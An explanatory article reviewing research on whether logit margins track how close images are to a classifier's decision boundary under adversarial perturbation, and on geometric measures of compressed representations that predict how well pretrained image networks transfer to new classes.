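An attacker can change an image in any direction, so the shortest distance to the decision boundary matters regardless of which features supply the margin. This distance, called the input margin, takes a lot of computation to estimate, while the logit margin needs almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the logit margin can substitute for the input margin, so that a deployed system could flag images whose predicted class would change under a small perturbation.

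The images compared here are given to the same network, so the overall scale of the logits does not matter. The logit margin is misleading only if the relation between logits and pixels differs from image to image.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins and input margins put all inputs in the same order:

$$m_{\text{input}}(x_1) \le m_{\text{input}}(x_2) \iff m_{\text{logit}}(x_1) \le m_{\text{logit}}(x_2).$$

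An image is vulnerable at attack size $\epsilon$ if its input margin is at most $\epsilon$. Suppose two networks have the same input margins on four images but different logit margins:

| Image | Input margin | Logit margin, network 1 | Logit margin, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 6/255 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 9/255 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| D | 12/255 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At an attack size of 8/255, images A and B are vulnerable. In network 1, which is margin-consistent, flagging every image with a logit margin below 1.5 identifies exactly these two. In network 2, any threshold high enough to flag B also flags C, which is safe.

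Ngnawé and colleagues prove that if a network is margin-consistent, then for every attack size some logit threshold perfectly separates the vulnerable images from the robust ones. Conversely, leaving aside exact ties, a network is margin-consistent if such a threshold exists for every attack size and every finite set of images.

In the first half of the proof, the threshold is the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable image has an input margin no larger than that image's, so by consistency its logit margin is no larger than the threshold, and it is flagged as vulnerable. Every robust image has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above the threshold.

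For the second half, suppose the network is not consistent. Then there are two images, like B and C in network 2, where C has the larger input margin but B has the larger logit margin. If the attack size equals B's input margin, B is vulnerable and C is not, but every threshold that catches B also catches C.

The theorem requires a threshold for every attack size. A network can separate the images well at a single size without being consistent. At 4/255, for example, only A is vulnerable, and a threshold of 1 works for both networks.

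### Results on adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. All had undergone adversarial training, and most came from RobustBench, a public collection of such networks.

To estimate the input margins, they ran an attack called FAB on all 10,000 test images of each dataset. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and they placed no limit on the size of that change. The result is an upper bound on the true margin. As a check, they compared the share of test images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255 with the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

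Margins estimated this way also give the accuracy that remains at every other attack size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends judging robustness by the whole curve of accuracy against attack size instead of a single point on it.

The table shows how well the logit margin ranks the images. The last column gives the share of robust images it wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones. Two CIFAR-10 networks, trained with MMA and DyART, have their own rows.

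| Networks | Attack size | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DyART, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 10 on CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| 5 on ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

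False alarms can be a burden even at a correlation of 0.75, where the two margins rank 87.5% of image pairs in the same order. If half of 10,000 images are vulnerable and the false-alarm rate is 20%, a threshold that catches 4,750 of the 5,000 vulnerable images also flags 1,000 robust ones. That may be acceptable when flagged images only go to a slower check, such as a full attack or formal verification, which is one of the uses Ngnawé and colleagues suggest.

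The ImageNet results come from only 1,000 images per network. The lowest ImageNet correlation, 0.63, was for the only vision transformer among the five networks. But three transformers on the smaller datasets had correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, so the architecture probably doesn't fully explain the low value.

Consistency and robustness are separate properties. The DyART network withstands attacks on 63.9% of images, the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, but has the second-lowest correlation. The least robust network, at 36.9%, has a correlation of 0.75. A developer therefore can't tell from a network's robustness whether its logit margins can be trusted.

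A logit threshold set for one network may not work for another, even when both have the same architecture. Catching 95% of vulnerable images requires a threshold of 11.04 for one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 1.20 for another. A developer therefore has to attack a sample of images to set the threshold for each network.

That sample can also be used to estimate robust accuracy without attacking every test image. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images and chose the logit margin threshold that best reproduced the robust accuracy on them. They then estimated robust accuracy on the full test set by counting the images that were correctly classified with margins above that threshold. The estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the consistent networks but inaccurate for the MMA and DyART networks. For most networks, 300 attacked images were enough to bring the average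 error below two percentage points.

The logit margin can also save computation during training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes it as a common measure for choosing which examples should receive adversarial training.

### Between pixels and logits

The logit margin is a shortcut for the hidden-layer margin at the last hidden layer. With $w_i$ for the weight vector of the predicted class $i$, the distance from the activations $h$ to the boundary with a rival $j$ is

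$$d_{ij}(h) = \frac{z_i(h) - z_j(h)}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $p$ denotes the norm that measures changes to the activations. For Euclidean distance, both $p$ and $q$ are 2. If the size of a change is the largest change in any one activation, then $q = 1$, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.

The nearest boundary need not be with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose one rival's logit trails by 2 and its weight vector is at a distance of 1 from the predicted class's, while another trails by 3 at a distance of 2. The boundaries are then 2 and 1.5 away, so the boundary with the lower-logit rival is closer. The logit margin doesn't account for the distances between weight vectors, but this matters little in practice. Using the exact distance to the boundary raised the correlation by at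 most 0.04 in any network, and for MMA it rose only from 0.28 to 0.32.

Most of the discrepancy must therefore arise before the last layer. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that a network is margin-consistent when its layers preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions toward the boundary. If moving an image by one unit always moved its activations by three, an image twice as far from the boundary in pixel space would also be twice as far in activation space.

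They tested two links in this chain, the first between the input margin and the distance the activations move when the attack flips the image, and the second between that distance and the logit margin. In the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 networks, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.83 for the first link and 0.69 to 0.82 for the second. The corresponding correlations were 0.57 and 0.46 for MMA, and 0.49 and 0.64 for DyART. These results fit the suggestion but don't prove it, since a correlation is much weaker than a constant ratio.

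### Why a Lipschitz bound does not fix the order

One might expect a network with a small Lipschitz constant to be margin-consistent, but the constant gives only a lower limit on each input margin. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a change to an image can flip its label only if

$$m_{\text{logit}}(x) \le \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert_2,$$

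where $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the logits. For a flip, the top logit must fall and a rival must rise by enough to close the gap between them. The most efficient way is to split the work equally. With a gap of 2, lowering one logit by 1 and raising the other by 1 produces a tie, and the length of that change is $\sqrt{2}$. If the network's Lipschitz constant is $L$, an image must move by at least $m_{\text{logit}}/(\sqrt{2}L)$ before its label can flip. This is a slightly better guarantee than the earlier one, which had 2 in place of $\sqrt{2}$.

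Suppose $\sqrt{2}L = 10$. Image A has a logit margin of 4 and an input margin of 0.5, while image B has a logit margin of 2 and an input margin of 0.9. The bound guarantees an input margin of at least 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. Both guarantees are true, but they rank the images in the wrong order because the logits change much more slowly around B than the bound allows.

The rate of change near each image matters more than the largest rate anywhere. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a guarantee in which the safe distance depends on the ratio of the logit margin to the local Lipschitz constant. The logit margin falls at an average rate of 8 per unit of distance between A and its nearest boundary point, compared with about 2.2 for B. Dividing each image's logit margin by its rate would recover the correct order. However, no efficient algorithm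 computes the local constant exactly, so this correction would lose the main advantage of the logit margin.

Developers can also use the bound during training. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a method by Tsuzuku and colleagues that adjusts the logit margins to account for the Lipschitz constant. The method strengthens the guarantees but doesn't force the local rates to be equal.

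### The two exceptions

The MMA and DyART networks both come from methods that enlarge input margins directly. Ding, Sharma and colleagues introduced MMA in *MMA Training* (2018), and *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) introduced DyART. Ngnawé and colleagues credit the MMA network to Wu and colleagues in one table, apparently by mistake, since they credit Ding and colleagues in another table and in the main text. The network's architecture, accuracy (84.36%) and robust accuracy (41.44%) also match the MMA entry in the RobustBench ranking, as reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website.

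MMA training minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - m_{\text{input}}(x)\} \; + \; \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} \text{loss}(x).$$

The first sum covers the training images that the network classifies correctly, and it rewards a larger input margin up to the cap $d_{\max}$. The second sum is an ordinary loss on the images the network gets wrong, weighted by $\beta$. For each correct image below the cap, the method searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, then reduces the loss at that point. Ding and colleagues prove that this moves the boundary away from the image. Ordinary adversarial training instead uses one perturbation size for all images.

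DyART takes into account how each training update moves the decision boundary, which can shift away from some images and toward others. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, DyART moves the boundary toward a smaller share of the images with small margins.

Such methods could weaken the link between the logit margin and the input margin. Suppose the gap between the top two logits falls in a straight line from 2 at the image to 0 at a distance of 0.5. Training can move the boundary out to 0.6 by raising the whole line, which increases the logit margin to 2.4, or by flattening the line, which leaves the logit margin at 2. If training raises the line more for some images and flattens it more for others, the logit margins no longer rank the images in the same order as the input margins.

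But this can't be the full explanation. One of the ten networks tested with Euclidean distance apparently also comes from MMA training. Its correlation of 0.66 is the lowest of the ten but far above 0.28, and its AUROC is 0.96. Ding and colleagues also show that ordinary adversarial training raises a lower bound on an image's margin when the chosen perturbation size is smaller than the margin, and an upper bound when it is larger. The methods therefore differ only in degree. Two networks are too few to establish that direct margin enlargement causes the inconsistency.

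### A learned pseudo-margin

When the logit margin is unreliable, the classifier's activations may still contain information about the input margin. For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network with five layers of 512 units to predict an image's input margin from the classifier's last hidden layer. They used 5,000 training images whose input margins they had estimated with adversarial attacks, and set aside 1,000 of these for validation.

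For MMA, the predicted value, called a pseudo-margin, raised the correlation with the input margin from 0.28 to 0.57 and the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.88, and reduced false alarms from 83% to 51%. For DyART, it raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.62 and the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.94, and reduced false alarms from 83% to 33%.

The hidden layer in these two networks therefore contains information about vulnerability that the gap between the top two logits does not capture. Even so, the pseudo-margin ranks images less well in these two networks than the plain logit margin does in any of the other 17 CIFAR-10 networks. It also requires running thousands of attacks before deployment, although each new image then needs only one pass through a small extra network.

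### Networks without adversarial training

An ordinarily trained network in the RobustBench ranking reaches 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any of the 19 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested. But its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%, so anyone choosing among these networks by accuracy alone would pick the only one that an attacker can fool on every image.

Every correctly classified image in such a network is vulnerable at this attack size, so the logit margin cannot help separate safe images from vulnerable ones. Input margins still vary at much smaller scales, but Ngnawé and colleagues caution that these margins may not be meaningful when all images lie so close to the boundary. The useful warning is that the whole network is fragile, which a developer can discover by attacking a handful of images.

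### Images that an attacker has already changed

The experiments test whether the logit margin of an unmodified image shows that an attack on it would succeed. A deployed system may instead receive an image that an attacker has already altered. Ngnawé and colleagues found that images altered by FAB had very small logit margins. In one network, 99% of these margins were below 0.06, compared with a detection threshold of 11.04.

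This is weak evidence of protection, because FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the decision and so stops just past the boundary. Other attacks need not stop there. If an image has an input margin of 1/255 and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, the attacker can use most of that change to push the image deeper into the wrong class, where the logit margin can be wide again.

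Kalita and Singh observed this on 14 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. They used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the image to increase the loss, with a budget of only 2/255. Softmax confidence, which is closely related to the logit margin, distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than chance, because the networks were usually more confident on the attacked images. A score based on whether the prediction stays the same under small changes such as blur and noise reached 0.83. An attacker who knows about this score can evade it by looking for wrong predictions that are also stable, but such attacks succeed much less often.

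Adversarially trained networks might resist adversarial images better, because their logits vary more slowly as the image changes. Ngnawé and colleagues did not study inputs crafted to have a wide logit margin, which they leave to future work, so their results do not justify using the margin to detect attacks in progress.

### Could long training erase the signal?

Late in training, after a classifier has reached zero training error, its last-layer activations can undergo neural collapse, in which the activations of all images in a class converge on the class average. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin, so the margin could no longer rank them.

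Ngnawé and colleagues raise this possibility but note that real networks do not collapse completely. They argue that the remaining differences from the class average contain the information about distance. A rank correlation ignores the size of those differences, so a partial collapse would lower the correlation only if it changed their order.

Other evidence suggests that collapse is often far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on handwritten digits but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) followed networks on two image and two text datasets and found no strong evidence of collapse, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. These results concern ordinary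 training, so the effect of very long adversarial training on margin consistency remains unknown.

### Errors and mild disturbances

A vulnerable image can still be classified correctly, because an image can lie close to the boundary on either side. Vulnerability and error are still related. *RAT* (2025) uses the input margin as a confidence score for detecting errors and finds that it outperforms other common scores on many benchmarks.

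Kalita and Singh found that a prediction's stability under mild random changes to the image was a less effective way to detect errors than the logit margin or softmax confidence. They applied six changes to each image: a slight rotation, noise, blur, JPEG compression, and small changes in brightness and contrast. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the stability score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.874 for the logit margin and 0.876 for softmax confidence. The latter two also required only between a fifteenth and an eighth of the computation.

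The logit margin can also provide a guarantee against these mild changes. Kalita and Singh apply all six to 1,000 calibration images and record $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest movement of the logits for each image. For a risk of 5%, they sort these values and take the 951st smallest as the threshold. They certify any new image whose logit margin is above the threshold, without computing altered versions of it. The chance that an image is certified and one of the six changes still alters its predicted class is at most 5%. The calibration images need no labels, but they must come from the same source as the new ones. The guarantee held in all 84 runs. It does not cover adversarial attacks, which can move the logits much further than the changes used for calibration.

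### Medical images and text

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply margin consistency to microscope images of lung tumors in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*. Their Kendall correlations, 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, measure the agreement between activations and logits, which the last linear layer already links. Although the values look similar to the earlier results, they do not show that the logit margin tracks how far an attacker would have to move a tumor image.

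For language models, even defining the input margin is difficult, because words change in discrete steps and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. However, one can still measure how far the scores move. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that a correct answer stays correct after a change to the input if every class score moves by less than half the logit margin. With scores of 3 and 2, the margin is 1, so the first class stays ahead if both scores move by less than 0.5. This result applies to any classifier, including a language model that chooses among a fixed set of label words, but it does not show how far a rewording can move the scores.

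*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes that movement in the margin. For a linear classifier applied to a text's representation, it subtracts from the margin a linear estimate of the largest shift that any paraphrase within a set budget could cause. Suppose one text has a margin of 2 and paraphrases can shift its score by up to 2.5, while another has a margin of 1 and paraphrases can shift its score by up to 0.4. The adjusted margins are −0.5 and 0.6, so a paraphrase could flip the classification of only the first text, even though its ordinary margin is wider.

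## Compressed image representations and failure on new classes

A margin describes a decision that a network already makes. Developers often reuse a trained network for classes it has never seen. They remove its last layer and train a new linear classifier on the features that the remaining layers compute. A network that distinguishes cats from trucks has no decision boundary between two species of orchid, so there is no margin between them to measure until the new classifier is trained.

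In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning in how a network's activations arrange the training classes. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several architectures and two optimizers. For each combination, they tried 16 pairs of learning rate and weight decay with three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% training accuracy and reached 88% to 95% on test images. Chou and colleagues then froze the networks and trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer to recognize the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. Networks with nearly identical CIFAR-10 accuracy could differ drastically on this task.

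Suppose networks A and B have to distinguish animals from vehicles, and each has two activations. In both networks, the first activation is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. The second activation in A is +1 for striped things and −1 for plain ones, but in B it is always zero. Both networks classify animals and vehicles perfectly, and every input is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If the new task is to distinguish striped things from plain ones, a probe on A scores 100%, while a probe on B does no better than chance.

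### Class manifolds and the neurons needed to separate them

A class manifold is the cloud of activation points that all inputs of one class produce. In the example, the animals form two points in the first network and a single point in the second. In a real network, a class manifold can vary in many directions.

Chou and colleagues measure how easily a linear boundary can separate such clouds. They replace the layer's activations with a smaller number of random weighted sums and check whether a linear classifier can still separate the classes. The critical number of neurons, $N$, is the smallest number of sums for which the classifier succeeds at least half the time. $N$ is small when the clouds are far apart and simple in shape. It measures how separable the classes are on average across random projections of the activation space, whereas the margin of a support vector machine describes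 the best available boundary in the full space.

The theory behind this measure splits $N$ into three geometric quantities:

$$N = \frac{P\,D}{U\,(1 + R^{-2})}.$$

$P$ is the number of classes. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the clouds vary, with most weight on the points that constrain the boundary. The effective radius $R$ is the spread of a cloud relative to the length of its center vector. The utility $U$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when a network has compressed its classes without making them easier to separate.

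Reducing $R$ from 1 to 0.5 raises $1 + R^{-2}$ from 2 to 5, so if $D$ and $U$ stay the same, $N$ falls by 60%. But $N$ can't fall below 1, because separating two clouds takes at least one neuron even when they have shrunk to points. The utility therefore approaches zero as the clouds approach points.

MobileNetV3-Large, a small image classifier, is available with two sets of weights, both trained on ImageNet. Version 1 has an effective dimension of 13.07 and a utility of 0.956, and version 2 has 10.06 and 0.924. If we assume a radius of 1 for both versions and consider two classes at a time, then

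$$N_1 = \frac{2 \times 13.07}{0.956 \times 2} = 13.7, \qquad N_2 = \frac{2 \times 10.06}{0.924 \times 2} = 10.9.$$

Version 2 needs a fifth fewer neurons to separate its own classes. The assumption about the radius matters, since the order would reverse if version 2 had a radius above 1.3. But version 2 is also more accurate on ImageNet, at 75.3% compared with 74.0%. On other datasets, linear probes usually did better with version 1:

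| New dataset | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 41.6% | 34.9% |
| Flowers | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| Cars | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Textures | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| Food | 72.8% | 71.9% |
| Places | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Skin lesions | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Plant and animal species | 36.6% | 37.7% |
| Pets | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Chou and colleagues suggest that compression is a sign of overspecialized features and compare it to shortcut learning. A network that keeps only the information it needs to distinguish its training classes may lose details that distinguish other classes, like the stripes in the example. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not identify which features a compressed network has lost, and Chou and colleagues leave a stronger theoretical basis to future work.

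### How well the measures predicted transfer

For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues correlated each measure with probe accuracy on the new classes. They did this separately in 16 settings, each with one architecture, one optimizer and one new dataset, which was CIFAR-100 in 14 cases and a part of ImageNet in two. A conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the individual correlations. Their ranges are:

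| Measure on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Neural collapse ratio | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |

Higher test accuracy sometimes went with lower probe accuracy. For VGG-19 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the correlation between the two was −0.96, slightly stronger than the 0.94 for effective dimension, so networks that were more accurate on CIFAR-10 tended to do worse on CIFAR-100. With AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, the correlation for the same architecture was 0.41. A developer can't use test accuracy as a warning without knowing in advance whether high accuracy is a good or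 a bad sign. Effective dimension and utility had a positive correlation in every setting.

The effective radius appears in the same formula but did not consistently predict transfer. $N$ is therefore an ambiguous warning, because a low value can come from a small dimension, which was associated with poor transfer, or from a small radius, which was often associated with good transfer.

Chou and colleagues found similarly strong correlations when they computed the measures on the training images, so the warning requires class labels and a trained network but no held-out test set. Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and transfer poorly, so a higher dimension is a good sign only among networks that have learned their original task about equally well.

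Unlike the score in the 2020 competition on predicting generalization, these correlations do not account for the learning rate and weight decay. Each could affect both compression and transfer, so a developer who already knows them might learn little more from the dimension.

### Neural collapse and numerical rank

Two older measures of compression were less consistent. The first comes from neural collapse, in which each class's activations converge on their average late in training. According to *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), the class means also spread out until they are nearly equally far apart, and the last layer's weights align with this arrangement.

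Chou and colleagues measure the convergence within classes with the ratio

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{P}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance of the activations, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and the dagger marks an inverse that leaves out directions in which the means hardly differ. If two classes have a within-class variance of 1 along the line between their means, and the means have a variance of 4 along that line, then NC1 is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.125$. A smaller NC1 means a more complete collapse.

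This definition may explain why NC1 was a poor guide in many settings. Ten class means differ in at most nine directions, so NC1 excludes all variation within classes outside those nine. In the example with animals and vehicles, the class means differ only in the first activation and the stripes affect only the second, so NC1 is zero for both networks, even though only one has lost the stripes. The animals vary in one direction in the first network and in none in the second, so a measure of dimension distinguishes the two.

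The second older measure, numerical rank, counts the directions in which a class has at least a thousandth of the variance of its widest direction. It comes from work on the "tunnel effect", which found that probe accuracy on new classes falls from layer to layer as the rank of their activations falls. The participation ratio, another common measure, gives more weight to directions with more variance:

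$$D_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. If a class has variances of 1, 1 and 1, its rank and its participation ratio are both 3. If the variances are 1, 0.01 and 0.0005, the rank is 2 and the participation ratio is 1.02. Rank counts a faint direction as much as a strong one, while the participation ratio almost ignores it. Neither considers whether a direction helps to separate the classes, which is what effective dimension adds.

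Numerical rank correlated positively with transfer in all 16 settings, but the correlation was as low as 0.30 for VGG-19 with stochastic gradient descent. Chou and colleagues also point out that earlier work on rank and collapse mostly compared layers within one network. A measure that identifies the best layer in a network may not identify the best of several networks.

Collapse can also be a good sign. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* cites evidence that pretrained models transfer better when their activations are more collapsed on the new dataset. Tight clusters of the new classes are easy to separate. This is compatible with the results on CIFAR-10, where tight clusters of the old classes may have formed by discarding information needed for the new ones. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Galanti and colleagues that collapse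 can extend to new classes if a network has trained on enough classes with many examples each. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so networks trained on it may be especially prone to discarding useful variation.

### Choosing between two versions of a pretrained network

Chou and colleagues next tested their measures on networks that other people had trained, using 20 architectures from the public collection of PyTorch, a neural network library. Each architecture comes with two sets of weights, and version 2 is always more accurate on ImageNet, often because of a newer training recipe. For each set of weights, they drew 100 random pairs of ImageNet classes, with 50 images per class, and averaged the effective dimension and utility. They predicted that the version with the higher values would transfer better, but made this prediction only if both differences exceeded the combined standard errors.

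This gave a prediction for 15 architectures. Chou and colleagues then compared linear probes on the nine datasets in the MobileNet table and reported that the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%.

The count does not match the number of verdicts, because 15 architectures and nine datasets give 135 comparisons, but the paper's table lists only 14 architectures. The poster includes the missing one, a ResNeXt, for which the verdict was right on five of the nine datasets. Including it brings the total to 97 correct verdicts out of 135, or 72%.

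A bigger problem is that 14 of the 15 verdicts favored version 1. Someone who always chose version 1, without measuring anything, would have done nearly as well:

| Rule for choosing a version | Right out of 135 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always version 2) | 44 | 33% |
| Always version 1 | 90 | 67% |
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 97 | 72% |
| The better version of each pair, known in hindsight | 104 | 77% |

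The last rule falls short of 100% because it has to choose one version of each architecture for all nine datasets, as the geometric measures do.

The measures' lead of seven comparisons over "always version 1" comes entirely from Wide ResNet-50, the only architecture on which the two rules disagree. There, version 2 had the higher dimension and utility, and it transferred better on eight of the nine datasets. This result favors the measures, but a single architecture is little evidence.

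The five architectures without a verdict also give some support. The 37% for ImageNet accuracy matches 67 of 180 comparisons, so it apparently covers all 20 architectures. Subtracting the 44 correct comparisons above leaves 23 of 45 for these five, so neither version was clearly better there. Where the measures favored version 1, it won 71% of the comparisons. The measures therefore seem to indicate when the choice of version matters, which a rule of always choosing version 1 can't do.

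The 135 comparisons are also far from independent. The nine comparisons for each architecture involve the same two networks, and eight of the 15 verdicts concern one family, RegNet. If the newer recipe harms transfer in one RegNet, it probably does so in the others too.

The verdicts were right in 79% of comparisons for convolutional networks but only 44% for the three vision transformers. The transformer pairs also differ in that training on ImageNet changed only the output layer of an already trained network in version 1, but all the layers in version 2. The size of the drop in dimension is not a reliable measure of the harm, because the largest drop of all 15 pairs, from 9.56 to 6.49, was in a transformer whose version 2 did better on five of the nine datasets.

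Counting wins also ignores the size of the accuracy differences. In one RegNet, version 1 reached 40.4% on aircraft and version 2 only 23.0%. On pets, version 2 won in 12 of the 15 pairs, but never by more than two percentage points. For convolutional networks, version 1 is therefore a better choice than it appears from the number of wins.

Several other measures did about as well as effective dimension and utility. Chou and colleagues tried neural collapse, numerical rank, within-class distance and the participation ratio, alone and in pairs, and got between 62% and 76% of comparisons right. Each measure can be inconclusive for different architectures, so these percentages may cover different comparisons. Still, the results give no reason to prefer the more elaborate measures for this task.

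A developer who has labeled images of the new classes can train a probe on each version and compare the results. The geometric measures are more useful when the new classes are still unknown or there are too many candidate networks to test. They matter less if the developer retrains the whole network. When Chou and colleagues did this on flowers and cars, both versions ended with similar accuracy, although version 1 sometimes learned faster at first.

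### How much the new classes resemble the old

The results for pets and aircraft suggest that the harm from compression depends on the new classes. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so a network that specializes in ImageNet classes also learns much of what it needs to classify pets. Recognizing ImageNet classes requires far less knowledge of the differences between 100 variants of aircraft.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analyze this dependence mathematically. They consider a network with two layers after a single step of training, in the limit of very large networks and datasets. For two training classes, the step changes the features mainly along one direction,

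$$\beta = \frac{1}{n} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the $n$ training inputs and $y$ labels them +1 or −1. If a new class has mean input $\mu$, its similarity to the training data is $\beta \cdot \mu$. Yoo and colleagues find that a new class forms a tighter cluster as the size of this similarity grows. Two new classes move apart if their similarities have opposite signs and closer together if they have the same sign.

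Suppose $\beta = (1, 0)$. New classes with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0) have similarities to $\beta$ of 2 and −2, so training has made them easier to separate. New classes with means (2, 3) and (2, −3) are further apart in the input, but both have a similarity of 2. The learned part of the features is the same for both means, so only what remains of the random starting weights can distinguish them.

Experiments on photographs of cars, birds, clothing and other products mostly agreed with the theory. New classes usually formed better clusters when they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding related classes to the training data improved the clusters, but adding unrelated ones did not. A measure computed only on the old classes can't account for how similar the new classes are to them, which limits how well it can predict transfer to any particular dataset.

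### Corrupted images of the same classes

Chou and colleagues report that the link between compression and failure did not carry over to corrupted images, which limits their method. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same ten classes with noise, fog, pixelation and other corruptions. The networks could use their original output layers, so no probe was needed. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images, although it did not work in every case. The geometric patterns varied with the type of corruption.

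An earlier study from the same group, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), found that the same change in training can have opposite effects on performance under the two kinds of shift. It compared networks with increasingly "rich" training, meaning that their features moved further from the random starting point. Richer training raised accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10C, but probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped sharply when training was richest.

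The example with stripes suggests a reason. A corruption that blurs away the stripes doesn't affect either network's decision between animals and vehicles, because the boundary depends only on the first activation. If the boundary also depended slightly on the second activation, the network that had discarded the stripes would be safer. Discarding a detail can protect a network from changes in that detail, but it also makes the network useless for tasks that require the detail.

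A low effective dimension may therefore be a reason for caution if a hospital wants to reuse a network's features to recognize new diseases, but it is not a general sign of fragility. If the diseases stay the same and the hospital has only bought a noisier scanner, test accuracy is probably a better guide.

### Studies that favor low dimension

Other work from 2026 links better performance to lower dimension. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, studied image models of four architectures, mainly ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They estimated dimension from the distances between each image's activations and those of its nearest neighbors. On a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle around a point takes in four times as many neighbors, while in three dimensions doubling the radius of a sphere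 takes in eight times as many. The rate of growth thus reveals the local dimension. For a point whose $j$-th nearest neighbor is at distance $T_j$, the estimate from its $K$ nearest neighbors is

$$\frac{K-1}{\ln(T_K/T_1) + \ln(T_K/T_2) + \dots + \ln(T_K/T_{K-1})}.$$

Models with a lower local dimension had higher ImageNet accuracy, and their activations better predicted human brain activity in response to the same photographs. The relation weakened when Yu and colleagues used larger neighborhoods. Larger models and models trained on more data also had a lower local dimension, so scale could explain part of the relation.

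This finding conflicts less with the work of Chou and colleagues than it first appears to, because Yu and colleagues use "generalization" to mean accuracy on ImageNet, not on new classes. In 14 of the 15 pairs of pretrained networks, the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy also had the lower effective dimension. The two studies measure dimension differently, but both associate compression with success on the original classes.

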